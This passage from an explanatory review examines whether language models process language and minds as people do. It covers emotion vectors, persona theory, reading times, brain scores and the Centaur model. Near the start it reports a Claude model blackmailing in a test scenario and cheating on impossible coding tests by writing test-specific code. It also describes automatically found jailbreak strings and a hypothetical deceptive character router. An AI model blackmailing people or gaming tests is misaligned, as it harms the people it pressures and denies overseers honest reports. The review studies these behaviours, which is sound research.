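The researchers used an early version of Sonnet 4.5, because the final version recognised the scenario as a test too often to blackmail anyone. Other vectors had less obvious effects. The "happy" and "sad" vectors both reduced blackmail. A little anger increased it, but with a lot of anger the model told the whole company about the affair, so it had nothing left to threaten him with.

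In another experiment, the model had to write code for tests that no honest solution could pass. It could admit this or cheat, for example by writing code that worked only for the test cases. Across seven such tasks, cheating rose from about 5% with the "desperate" vector strongly subtracted to about 70% with it strongly added. The model's text often showed no sign of desperation while it cheated, so the vector changed the model's behaviour as well as its tone.

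These results meet the standard for tracking mental states better than a probe alone could, because the vectors both respond to emotional situations and change the behaviour that follows. Sofroniew and colleagues call this "functional emotions" and take no position on whether the model feels anything. They also point out that the vectors differ from human emotions in important ways. The vectors mostly track whichever emotion matters for the next few words, whereas a person who has had terrible news is still sad while reading a cheerful sentence. When a text returned to a person whose mood it had described earlier, the vector for that mood became active again. The model seems to look up the emotion when it is relevant, much as it looks up what Carla put in her cup.

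Sofroniew and colleagues tried to find a lasting record of a character's mood by training a classifier on conversations in which the speaker hid the emotion or talked about something else. The classifier did well on similar conversations, but in ordinary documents it responded to passages with little emotion, so they did not trust it. They also found no emotion vectors reserved for the Assistant. The model uses one set for whoever is speaking and another for the other party, whether the two are a user and an AI or people in a story. People, by contrast, feel their own emotions from a single point of view.

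Most of this machinery probably comes from next-token prediction. The vectors' activity in Sonnet 4.5 and its base model correlated at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones. Post-training made the Assistant more brooding and reflective, and less playful and spiteful. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) similarly found that probes could read emotion from base models as well as from post-trained ones. However, the causal experiments on blackmail and cheating used only the post-trained model.

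### Mistakes that no character would make

Some assistants that can do advanced mathematics have said that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, or miscounted the letter R in "strawberry". Marks and colleagues also report that Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, confirmed it in its private reasoning, answered that it was incorrect, then apologised and said it was true. Any of this would be unusual in a person or in a character invented by a writer.

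Marks and colleagues reply with the example of a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may want the character to be wrong, or may not know the right temperature, but either way is trying to write a believable character. The mistake would count against the theory only if the number served some other purpose, such as a coded message to the reader. Marks and colleagues think that most of the strange mistakes are like the author's ignorance. For 3 + 5 = 8, they suggest a conflict between two things the model had learned about the Assistant, that it knows arithmetic and that it tends to say "No" to simple yes-or-no questions about sums, perhaps because they look like trick questions.

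A harder case is the strings of apparent nonsense that make an assistant answer harmful requests it was trained to refuse. Researchers find these strings by automatic search, adjusting the text until the reply begins with something like "Sure". Such a string seems unlikely to contain any information about the Assistant's character. Marks and colleagues think it exploits a fault in the network, much as someone might change what a character does by getting the author drunk. Once the reply has begun with "Sure", the most plausible continuation is for the character to go on helping.

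These explanations are reasonable, but they make the theory harder to refute. If human-like behaviour counts as evidence for a character, and inhuman behaviour counts as a character performed badly, almost any result would fit. A real test would require predicting which mistakes come from the network and which from the Assistant before anyone sees them. Accepting these explanations also means accepting much of the other side's case, because on this account the Assistant's intentions are human-like but the machinery that implements them may not be, as when Claude gives the right sum without carrying digits.

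Post-trained models also have some features that their base models lack, often for refusing requests or answering questions about the model's own emotions. In one study, these made up less than 1% of all features. Marks and colleagues, who cite the study, warn that current tools may mainly find features reused from the base model, because those learned from scratch in post-training may be harder to interpret.

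### A biased coin

The result that least fits a simple version of the theory comes from Marks and colleagues themselves. They wrote a message in which a user offers the model one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. Heads means working out the probability of rolling a seven with two dice, one of Claude Sonnet 4.5's favourite tasks. Tails means writing a program to poison a city's water supply. The user's message stops just as the coin lands, and the model has to predict the next word.

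A pure predictor should give heads and tails about the same probability. Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. The pattern held on average over 50 versions, which paired each of five favourite tasks with each of five disliked ones and swapped the sides of the coin. The base model typically gave each side about 50%.

The missing word was part of the user's text, so the Assistant's preferences had affected text that was not its own. This rules out the idea that post-training only specifies which character is speaking and leaves the predictor unchanged. It doesn't show that the network has goals of its own, because the Assistant's traits may affect everything the model writes, or the model may have learned to predict that events will turn out as the Assistant would like.

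It is also unclear why the base model predicted a fair coin. Its preferences may not have affected its predictions, or it may have had no strong preference against poisoning the water. In support of the second explanation, Sofroniew and colleagues found that the base model of Sonnet 4.5, when made to answer as an assistant, had much the same preferences as the finished model but was less averse to harmful tasks. Repeating the test with two harmless tasks, one liked and one disliked by both models, could help to separate these explanations.

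### What is behind the character?

If the Assistant is a character, it might be played by an alien agent that has its own goals and plays the part only while that suits it. People usually draw this agent as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster, behind a smiling mask. The RLHF Book, an online guide to training models with human feedback, traces the picture to a drawing posted in December 2022, a month after ChatGPT's launch. On this view, knowing the Assistant well would not be enough to predict the system, since the agent could stop playing the Assistant in an unfamiliar situation.

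At the other extreme is the view that the network is a neutral simulator, which janus compares to the laws of physics and Marks and colleagues compare to an operating system. The simulator has no goals, so any goals in the output come from the character. Post-training might change the simulation or add something like a content filter, but it would not create a new agent. If this is right, making an assistant safe only requires giving the Assistant character good intentions.

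An intermediate possibility is a router, a simple learned mechanism that decides which character should speak. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Post-training rewards the model for denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to write as an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob, who honestly doesn't know, whenever the subject comes up. If it switched, the system as a whole would deceive its users although no character lied, so a search for dishonest intentions in the characters would find nothing. A router trained to keep users engaged could similarly switch characters until one held the user's attention.

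Marks and colleagues also consider characters behind the Assistant, such as a human-like actor playing it or an implied author writing a story in which a helpful AI is slowly corrupted. These characters would still be based on human text, so human psychology and literature would be some guide to them.

The evidence counts against both the shoggoth view and a strictly neutral simulator, but it doesn't show which view between them is right. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without chat formatting, it continued the line as if it were part of a data file for a Python notebook. An agent with its own goals would have little reason to do that, and Marks and colleagues see few signs of goals outside conversations. But a cunning agent might behave like an ordinary predictor in ordinary cases, so such examples weaken the shoggoth view without ruling it out. The coin flips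 count against a strictly neutral simulator, but not against one in which the Assistant's traits leak.

### More reinforcement learning

The simplicity argument depends on post-training being fairly light and asking for things a human-like character could do. Both conditions may hold less well as developers use more reinforcement learning. A reader of the LessWrong forum post by Marks and colleagues pointed to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which reinforcement learning begins to have a significant effect as it comes to use more computing power than pre-training. *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, an essay about the safety of superintelligent AI, accepts that it is fairly easy to select a helpful and harmless character, but argues that personas are an incomplete model of current and future AI behaviour.

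It is unclear how much post-training can teach a model from scratch. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pre-training text, which suggests that post-training mainly draws out existing abilities. They cite another study in which small models trained on difficult chess puzzles seemed to acquire abilities they had previously lacked. Wang and colleagues' experiments show that reinforcement learning can work through characters, but the experiments rewarded models for bad answers, which a villain in a story might give. Marks and colleagues expect more trouble from tasks that no character in the training text has faced, such as interpreting the output of industrial sensors or running hundreds of factories at once. A character would be little help with such tasks, so a mechanism built from scratch might be the simpler solution.

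They had not noticed their theory becoming a worse guide to behaviour during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training, though they had not measured this. They also point out that each new model learns from text that includes conversations with earlier chatbots and writing about them, so the idea of an AI assistant becomes more detailed with every generation. Later models could therefore keep reusing a character from their training text even as that character became less like any human being.

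## Do models process language as human readers and brains do?

Different processes can produce a character that sounds human, so researchers have compared the processes by checking language models against measurements of people, such as how long they look at each word when reading, how they sort things into categories and how their brains respond to sentences. Most of the models in the reading and brain studies are base models, so these studies are direct evidence about what next-token prediction produces.

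### Surprisal and reading times

After "I purchased a", "banana" is more predictable than "cassowary", and people generally read predictable words faster. Psycholinguists measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂ p(word | the words before it)

If a model gives "banana" a probability of 1 in 64, the word's surprisal is 6 bits. If it gives "cassowary" a probability of 1 in 65,536, the surprisal is 16 bits. A word's surprisal is the same quantity as the model's prediction loss on that word, so a model with a lower loss assigns text lower surprisal on average.

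To measure reading times, researchers track people's eyes or have them press a key to reveal each new word. They then fit a regression such as

log reading time ≈ a × word length + b × position in sentence + c × surprisal

with further terms for differences between readers. They fit it with and without the surprisal term. The more the term raises the likelihood of the observed times, the better the model's expectations match the readers'.

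In early studies of small models, the models that predicted the next word better also fitted human reading times better. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the opposite in larger models. They tested 17 models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families, with between 124 million and 66 billion parameters. The reading times came from 181 people reading ten stories and ten people reading 67 newspaper editorials. In every family, the smallest model fitted the reading times best and each larger model fitted them worse, although the larger models predicted the text better. The trend was statistically significant in five of the six combinations of family and dataset.

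The larger models' errors in predicting reading times were mainly on nouns, adjectives and names. The average surprisal of these words typically fell by more than 2 bits between the smallest and largest model in a family, so the largest model gave them more than four times the probability. The regression then predicted that people would read them faster than they did. For example, "Presley" is easy for a model to predict after "Elvis", but earlier experiments had found that people take extra time to read famous names, perhaps because the names call up so many associations.

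Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, then looked for the point at which the trend reverses. They used copies of eight Pythia models saved during training, all of which learned from the same text in the same order. Most of the models fitted reading times best after about two billion tokens, less than 1% of the way through training. At that point, model size made no systematic difference, but by the end of training, after 300 billion tokens, the larger models fitted worse. Too much training text therefore seems to cause the problem, and larger models can learn more from it. The researchers also trained even smaller transformers, and those below a certain size fitted reading times worse as well.

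### Reading by word pairs

Two billion tokens is also roughly when the Pythia models' predictions most resemble those based on simple counts of short word sequences. An *n*-gram model estimates a word's probability from how often it followed the previous *n* − 1 words in a collection of text. A bigram model uses only the previous word, and a unigram model uses none, so it records only how common each word is. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) proposes that such statistics shape reading times, and that a transformer fits reading times worse once it has learned to use more of the context.

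They first calculated *n*-gram surprisal from six collections of text, the largest with trillions of tokens, and compared it with the eye movements of people reading 55 passages. Unigram and bigram surprisal generally correlated most strongly with reading times, and the correlation fell with each further word of context.

They then followed three families of transformers through training. For each saved copy, they calculated how strongly its surprisal correlated with reading times and with bigram surprisal. The two correlations rose and fell together almost perfectly. For the time people spend on a word before their eyes first leave it, the *r* between them was 0.97 to 0.99 across the three families and two sets of readers. A model's resemblance to a bigram model therefore almost completely predicts how well it will fit reading times, though this doesn't mean that word pairs explain nearly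 all the variation in those times.

Michaelov and Levy also have a timing-based reason to expect this. Readers usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word, and the brain needs at least 110 milliseconds to prepare the next eye movement. A reader therefore has to start preparing to leave a word within about 450 milliseconds of first looking at the previous word. At that point the brain may still be retrieving the previous word's meaning, which produces an electrical response called the N400 between 300 and 500 milliseconds after the word appears. The eyes often have to move on before the reader has fully worked out what the sentence means so far.

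If this is right, the poor fit of large models is weaker evidence about how people understand language than it seems. Michaelov and Levy do not claim that people use only word pairs, and they cite evidence that stronger models predict the N400 better. As models improve, they can therefore get better at predicting one human measure and worse at predicting another. At their best, the transformers also fitted reading times slightly better than the raw counts did, perhaps because they had learned which words are related in meaning.

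Reading times are a weak test of whether models process language as people do. A table of word pairs fits them well, but it isn't a plausible model of a reader's mind. A poor fit does show that a model's expectations differ from a reader's, but the prediction loss rewards the model for predicting what the writer put next, not for sharing a reader's expectations. Someone who writes that Elvis Presley was born in Tupelo already knows this, while many readers do not. Learning the fact therefore helps a model predict the text but makes it worse at predicting how long people take to read it.

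### Too much knowledge or a different process?

A doctor reading a case report expects medical terms that slow down other readers. The doctor knows more but doesn't necessarily read differently, and the same could be true of a language model. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, distinguish two ways in which models exceed human readers, which they call superhuman long-term memory and superhuman short-term memory. The first is mostly a difference in knowledge, and the second is a difference in processing.

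Language models have much more knowledge to draw on than human readers do. An English-speaking child has encountered at most about 100 million words by the age of 12, whereas Llama 3 learned from as many as 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many. Models can also memorise a passage after seeing it only a few times. These differences explain why the largest errors in predicted reading times are on names and nouns, and why more training worsens the fit to human reading times. Oh and Linzen also cite a study of readers with specialist knowledge, in which training a model on some biology and physics textbooks improved its fit to these readers, but training it on too many made the fit worse.

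The second difference is memory, and it would remain even if a model knew exactly what a reader knows. A transformer can attend to any earlier word in its context, and the stored information doesn't fade. When a passage repeats, models give its words probabilities close to 1 the second time. People predict the repeated words less accurately, and their reading doesn't speed up as much as it would if they remembered the passage word for word.

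Grammar provides cleaner evidence, because a sentence can be difficult even when all its words are common and knowing more facts would not help much. In "The old man the boat", most readers take "the old man" as a phrase and have to start again when they reach "the boat", because "man" is the verb. People slow down severely at such points, but the models' surprisal predicts only mild difficulty. Models also handle sentences such as "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt" better than people do, and are less likely to accept errors such as "The keys on the table is rusty", possibly because a transformer can keep several readings of a sentence available at once and retrieve many earlier words in parallel.

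However, surprisal measures only how unexpected a word is. A reader who has misunderstood a sentence also has to work out a new structure for it, and surprisal may not reflect the time this takes. So even if a model's word probabilities exactly matched a reader's expectations, the delay predicted from them could still be too short.

Several researchers have weakened models' memory of earlier words, either by giving a model only the last few words or by making its attention favour recent ones, and this improved the models' fit to reading times. The improvement supports the explanation from short-term memory, but Michaelov and Levy's hypothesis also predicts it, because weakening a model's memory makes it more like an *n*-gram model. In one study that Oh and Linzen cite, giving transformers a human-like fading memory helped them learn language but worsened their predictions of reading times.

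Oh and Linzen call the existing evidence observational and preliminary. They propose testing what each reader knows before measuring how fast they read about it, and separately varying how much readers have to remember from earlier in a text. At present, models' extra knowledge is the better explanation for the errors on names and nouns, and this explanation gives no reason to think models use non-human methods. The evidence for a different process comes from the difficult sentences and repeated passages, and from the fact that a transformer's record of earlier words does not decay.

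### Robins, penguins and compression

In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch showed that people consider some members of a category better examples of it than others. For instance, they rate a robin as a better example of a bird than a penguin. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compares human categories with those in language models, using Rosch's ratings and those from a 1978 study by McCloskey and Glucksberg. Together the ratings cover 1,049 items in 34 categories.

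The researchers examined more than 40 models with up to 72 billion parameters. Most were transformers trained to predict the next token, such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Others were encoders such as BERT, which learns to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. They also tested Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods that give each word one fixed list of numbers, called an embedding. They could not include closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, because the tests require access to a model's internal numbers.

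The first analysis grouped the items by the similarity of their embeddings, using as many groups as there were human categories. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), agreement with the human categories was about 0.45 for embeddings taken before the first layer and about 0.55 for those from the best later layer. BERT, with only 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, and Word2Vec and GloVe did about as well as many modern models. Broad categories therefore seem easy to learn from text, even with methods much simpler than a transformer.

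The models did much worse on distinctions within a category. The researchers ranked the items in each category by how similar their embeddings were to the embedding of the category's name, such as "robin" to "bird", and compared this ranking with people's ratings. The rank correlation was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most of the next-token models.

Their third comparison used a score that combines compression with the loss of meaning:

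score = I(X;C) + β × average squared distance from an item to the centre of its group

I(X;C) is the number of bits that an item's group reveals about which item it is. Fewer, larger groups reveal less, so they compress more. The second term, called distortion, is small when the items in each group have similar embeddings. Shani and colleagues set β to 1 and found that the models' own groups had lower scores than the human categories at every number of groups they tried. They conclude that models compress aggressively and lose nuance, whereas people keep categories that are statistically inefficient but help them reason flexibly.

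This conclusion depends heavily on how they made the comparison. They formed the models' groups with *k*-means, which is designed to minimise distortion, and then measured the distortion of both sets of groups in the model's own embeddings. This gives *k*-means an advantage that the human categories could not have.

Suppose an embedding consists of a single number, with robin at 0, sparrow at 1, penguin at 5, salmon at 6 and trout at 7. The human categories, birds and fish, have a distortion of 2.9. *K*-means would put the penguin with the fish, which reduces the distortion to 0.5. Both groupings divide the animals into a group of three and a group of two, so I(X;C) is 0.97 bits for both. Classing the penguin as a fish therefore lowers the total score from 3.87 to 1.47 without any extra compression.

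A fairer comparison would also measure the distortion of both sets of groups using people's judgements of how similar the items are. Human categories might then have the lower score. The current score shows that human categories aren't the tightest groups in a model's embeddings, which we already knew from the imperfect agreement in the first test. It doesn't show that models compress concepts more than people do.

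### Is an embedding a concept?

The weak correlations with typicality don't depend on *k*-means, so they are better evidence of a difference. But embeddings are probably not a fair place to look for it. In Word2Vec, the embeddings are almost the whole model, so whatever it learns about robins has to be in them. In a transformer, the first embedding is only the input to dozens of layers. Placing "robin" especially close to "bird" at that stage would do little to improve predictions if later layers can compute how the two are related. This may be why older methods beat newer models on this measure, even though the newer models can explain why penguins are unusual birds.

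Shani and colleagues also tested later layers, by putting the words into short prompts, and found even weaker correlations with typicality. However, they chose the layer that best separated the categories, and a layer that represents all birds similarly may lose some of the differences among them. Another layer, or another direction within the same layer, could represent how typical each bird is.

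The people and the models also did different tasks. Rosch asked people how good an example each item was, while the researchers measured the distance between two lists of numbers. A closer comparison would ask a model Rosch's question, then use causal interventions to find which internal numbers its answer depends on. It would need unfamiliar items, since a model may have read about robins and penguins in psychology textbooks.

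Even a perfect match would be modest evidence that models use human methods, because people and models could organise concepts in the same way but reason with them differently. The comparison covers furniture, fruit and birds, not beliefs or feelings, so it does not address whether models track mental states.

### Fitting a model to a brain

Brain studies compare a model's internal numbers with recordings of people reading or listening. Some use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. Others use electrodes placed on the brain. Researchers give the model the same sentences, record its activations *a*, and fit a linear regression for the response *y* of each voxel or electrode:

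y ≈ w · a + c

A large model has more activations than there are sentences in a typical experiment, so researchers add a penalty that keeps the weights *w* small. They then predict the responses to sentences not used in the fitting and compare the predictions with the recordings. Because brain recordings are noisy, they often divide the result by how well other people's brains predict the same person's responses. The outcome is called a brain score.

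In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues calculated brain scores for 43 models on three sets of recordings. GPT2-XL, a next-token predictor with 1.5 billion parameters, scored highest. In one dataset it explained 100% of the variation that wasn't noise. The researchers took this as evidence that the brain may also be optimised to predict the next word. Models with random weights also scored surprisingly well, which led to speculation that the transformer's design is itself brain-like.

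*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the same recordings and found much more mundane explanations. In the main dataset, people read passages of three or four sentences, with one fMRI scan after each sentence. Earlier studies had chosen the test sentences at random, so the regression had often been trained on other sentences from the same passage. Brain signals change slowly, so scans taken close together look alike whatever the person is reading.

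Feghhi and colleagues showed how much this matters by building features with no information about language, based only on which scans belonged to the same passage and how close together they were. With randomly chosen test sentences, these features predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL did. They also accounted for 82% of the variation that GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 63% in the other.

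The researchers then repeated the analysis with whole passages left out of the fitting. GPT2-XL now explained only 3% to 4% of the raw variation in an average voxel, though noise would prevent any model from explaining all of it. They added simple features one group at a time to find out how much of GPT2-XL's success each could account for:

| Features included | First experiment | Second experiment |
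|---|---:|---:|
| Sentence length and position in the passage | 39% | 61% |
| + a fixed embedding for each word | 81% | 90% |
| + which sense of each word applies | 86% | 93% |
| + grammatical structure | 90% | 98% |

Most of the fit therefore came from features that a program could calculate without combining the words into a meaning. For GPT2-XL with random weights, sentence length and position alone accounted for 98% of the fit in one experiment and 100% in the other. In the electrode dataset, a word's position in its sentence accounted for 82% of the trained model's fit. On the third dataset, GPT2-XL did no better than chance.

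These results undermine the claim that a model had explained everything explainable in the brain's response to language, but they don't show that models and brains have nothing in common beyond word meanings and sentence length. The datasets were small, with five to nine people in each experiment, and Feghhi and colleagues accept that more data from each person might reveal a larger contribution from complex features.

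Other studies suggest that there is more to the fit between models and brains. Merlin and Toneva, in *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction* (2022), controlled for individual words and for how well the models predicted the next one. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), part of the fit in language regions remained. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) reports that models begin to fit the left side of the brain better than the right at around ten billion training tokens, just as they master grammar. Most people process language mainly on the left. Sentence length stays the same throughout training, so it can't easily explain why the difference appears at that point.

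*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) comes closer to a causal test by training models to lose their fit to brain recordings while keeping their ability to model language. These models did worse on linguistic tasks than comparison models that had kept the fit, so at least some of the information that models share with brains seems to matter for language. But a brain and a model both need to represent which noun goes with which verb, and they could do so by different procedures.

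A brain score has much the same limits as a probe. It shows that a linear formula can predict a brain's responses from a model's activations, but not that the brain works through the same steps as the model. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald and colleagues, 2023) argues for the resemblance but claims only some correspondence, and points out that models also learn things outside ordinary human language, such as where line breaks occur.

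### Outgrowing the language network

In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) studied how the fit changes during training. They used five sets of brain recordings and eight Pythia models, each saved at 34 points over 300 billion tokens. They tested the regression on new stories or topics, which avoids the problem with randomly chosen sentences.

They focused on the brain's *language network*, a group of areas mostly on the left side that respond strongly to sentences but hardly at all to music, arithmetic or lists of nonsense words. Neuroscientists locate it by comparing responses to sentences with responses to nonsense words, and the researchers used the same method to choose 128 units in each model. Units chosen this way seem to matter for language performance. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes tests on 18 models in which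 removing such units harmed performance on language tasks far more than removing random ones.

The models' fit to the brain barely changed over the first 128 million training tokens, then rose sharply and peaked between two and eight billion. After that it levelled off or fell, in small and large models alike. The models kept getting better at predicting text, but beyond about two billion tokens, better prediction no longer came with a better fit to the brain. The fit to reading times peaked at around the same point. Both results come from Pythia models and may partly reflect how those models learn.

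AlKhamissi and colleagues compared models' fit to the language network with two kinds of ability. *Formal competence* is knowledge of the rules of language, such as subject-verb agreement. *Functional competence* is the ability to use language together with world knowledge, common sense and social reasoning. The fit followed formal competence much more closely than functional competence, which developed later and was still improving after the fit had stopped rising.

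An untrained model still fitted about half as well as a trained one. AlKhamissi and colleagues attribute this to how transformers combine information across words, because untrained networks that did this fitted better than those that used only the last word. Feghhi and colleagues' results suggest that sentence length and position could explain at least some of the untrained model's fit, since a network that combines words can also encode how many there were.

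AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that models outgrow the language network because they come to rely on different mechanisms from people as their predictions become superhuman. But the models may also be developing abilities that people have in other parts of the brain. When a person works out what is wrong with an argument, much of the processing happens outside the language network. A model that learned to do this exactly as people do would not fit the language network any better.

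This matters especially for tracking mental states. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) notes that nonverbal theory-of-mind tasks do not activate the language network. People with brain damage confined to language areas can lose much of their language and still understand what others believe. A model's score on recordings from the language network could therefore be nearly the same whether it represents Rosa's mistaken belief about Dan perfectly or not at all. To compare how models and brains represent other people's minds, researchers would need recordings from the brain areas used for theory of mind, which AlKhamissi and colleagues recommend as a next step.

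## Can language models predict what people choose in experiments?

Psychology experiments are a good test of whether a language model has learned something general about people. A model can often predict an apology or a rhyme from what people usually write, but few people write down which key they pressed on the fortieth round of a laboratory task. If the model tracks what people believe and want, it should still predict their choices when the rules are unfamiliar, just as someone who knows a friend well could probably guess what that friend would choose in a game new to both of them. The test is imperfect because textbooks describe the best-known experiments and their usual results.

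### Ten million choices

In the largest test of this kind, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained a language model called Centaur on the results of 160 experiments (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*). They started with the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 70B and wrote out each participant's session in plain English, including the instructions, every choice and its outcome. The resulting dataset, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. They used the ordinary prediction loss but counted it only for the participants' choices. They left Llama's own weights unchanged and trained only a set of added weights, equal to 0.15% of the original number.

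Many of the tasks are "bandits", named after slot machines. Two or more options pay out at different rates, and the participant has to find the best one while earning as much as possible. For comparison, Binz and colleagues used cognitive models, which are formulas that psychologists have devised for particular kinds of task. They measured the average loss per choice, so lower is better:

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Cognitive model |
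|---|---:|---:|---:|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Bandit with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A loss of 0.44 corresponds to a probability of about 64% for the choice the person made, and a loss of 0.56 to about 57%. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one of the familiar experiments. The new story replaced spaceships with magic carpets. Psych-101 contained bandit tasks with two options and with more than three, but none with exactly three, and no logical reasoning tasks. Centaur also predicted people well in six other kinds of experiment, including moral decisions and economic games.

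The comparison put the cognitive models at a disadvantage in one respect. Binz and colleagues gave each cognitive model a single set of parameters for all participants, whereas psychologists usually fit the parameters to each person. Centaur could adapt to a participant's earlier choices. In the three-option bandit task, the cognitive model used parameters from a two-option task, and its loss of 0.98 was little better than the 1.10 from guessing evenly among the options.

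In another experiment, Binz and colleagues found a much simpler predictor that did as well as Centaur. Participants chose between two products, each rated good or bad by four experts of differing reliability. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, suggested that people count the good ratings and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie. This rule scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5 on a measure that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, where lower is better. The researchers then looked at the choices that only Centaur had predicted and saw that people sometimes followed a reliable expert against the majority. They replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies, which scored 71.7. Accurate prediction in this task therefore doesn't require a rich model of the mind. But people may themselves use something close to this formula, in which case the simple predictor also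 describes how they choose.

### Predicting the next key

Some people press the same key repeatedly, and others alternate. A model can learn to recognise such habits without any information about the task. To test how much these habits contribute to Centaur's predictions, Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks on which Centaur fitted people best and removed information from its input. They deleted the instructions in one version, replaced them with an order to answer "J" every time in another, and left only the participant's sequence of key presses in the most extreme version.

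Centaur still predicted choices significantly better than the cognitive models on two of the four tasks when given only the keys. It beat them on all four when it had no instructions or was told to answer "J". Liu and Ding also report that *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* found Centaur well ahead of the cognitive models when the instructions lacked crucial information. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and does not truly understand the instructions.

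The result with the keys alone is the most damaging, because Centaur can beat a cognitive model without any information about the problem the person was solving. The instruction to answer "J" is a weaker test. Centaur is meant to predict what a participant will do, so if the participant has been pressing other keys, it should predict that they will keep ignoring the instruction. Centaur also predicted best with the original input on every task, so it used information about the task as well as the participant's habits.

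Predicting one choice at a time is also easier than behaving like a person for a whole session. Suppose someone repeats their last choice 90% of the time and switches only when that option stops paying. A rule that ignores payments and always gives "same again" a probability of 0.9 has an average log loss of about 0.33, compared with 0.69 for a coin flip. If the rule were used to generate choices, it would switch at random about once in ten rounds, whether or not the current option was still paying.

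In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) used a similar rule to explain why they let Centaur play by itself. In one task, one of two options gave a reward 80% of the time for 50 rounds and then 20% of the time, while the other did the reverse. Centaur adapted weakly after the change, and in some runs it never switched. A version of Llama 3.1 70B without Centaur's extra training predicted individual choices less well but switched more convincingly. The comparison data came from a standard learning formula, not from people, so this task is weaker evidence about human behaviour than the other two tests.

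In the second test, people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one, since they have more chances to use what they learn. Centaur did not reproduce this difference. Binz and colleagues reported that on the same task Centaur earned about as much as people (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. The two studies used different statistics, which may explain the disagreement. The third test, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, was not in Psych-101. Participants sort cards by an unstated rule that changes without warning. Centaur made many more errors than people, and a specialised model predicted people's choices better than Centaur did.

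In theory, a model that perfectly predicted each next choice would also generate perfect sessions. Centaur's behaviour therefore shows that its predictions contain errors that matter when there is no record of a real person's choices to correct them.

### A memory for 256 digits

Psych-101 includes tests of short-term memory in which people repeat a list of digits. Most people manage about seven. Bowers (2025), a psychologist and one of Centaur's main critics, reported that the model showed no human-like limit when he and his colleagues made the lists longer, and sometimes repeated 256 digits perfectly. It could also respond accurately in one millisecond when asked to, which no person can do. According to lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, Centaur either kept a whole list or lost all of it, and the critics also instructed it to have a perfect memory.

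A faithful model of people would predict that they cannot obey an instruction to remember everything. Centaur's failure on long lists is more informative, because it suggests why Centaur does well on ordinary ones. It can learn how often people make mistakes on lists of the usual length without learning that their memory has a limit. Nothing in a transformer's design imposes that limit, and Oh and Linzen argue that the same superhuman memory partly explains the poor fit to reading times.

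In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and his colleagues add that even if Centaur behaved like a person in these tests, successful prediction would not be an explanation. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also questions whether reproducing behaviour indicates that a model shares the mechanisms of human cognition. Binz and colleagues say turning Centaur into a theory of cognition is the next step, so they don't claim to have one already.

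### A thousand interviews

Centaur learns how participants in general behave, while a "digital twin" simulates one particular person. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and their views on society. They put each transcript into a language model's prompt and instructed the model to answer as that person. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, a post-trained model from 2026.

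The main test was 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. Participants answered the questions twice, two weeks apart, which shows how consistent people are with themselves:

| Source of the prediction | Answers that match the person's |
|---|---:|
| Random guessing | 35.0% |
| The most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Claude with demographic details | 60.4% |
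| Claude with the interview | 69.4% |
| Claude with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Decision trees trained on other participants | 72.6% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

An earlier version of the study became known for a figure of 85%, which *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) repeats. It means that the simulations matched people's answers 85% as well as people matched their own. By the same calculation, simulations based on the interviews now reach 87%, but giving everyone the most common answer would reach 75%. A more informative measure is how far the simulations get from that 75% towards 100%, which represents people's own consistency. Simulations based on the interviews get halfway, and those based on the interviews and survey together get two thirds of the way.

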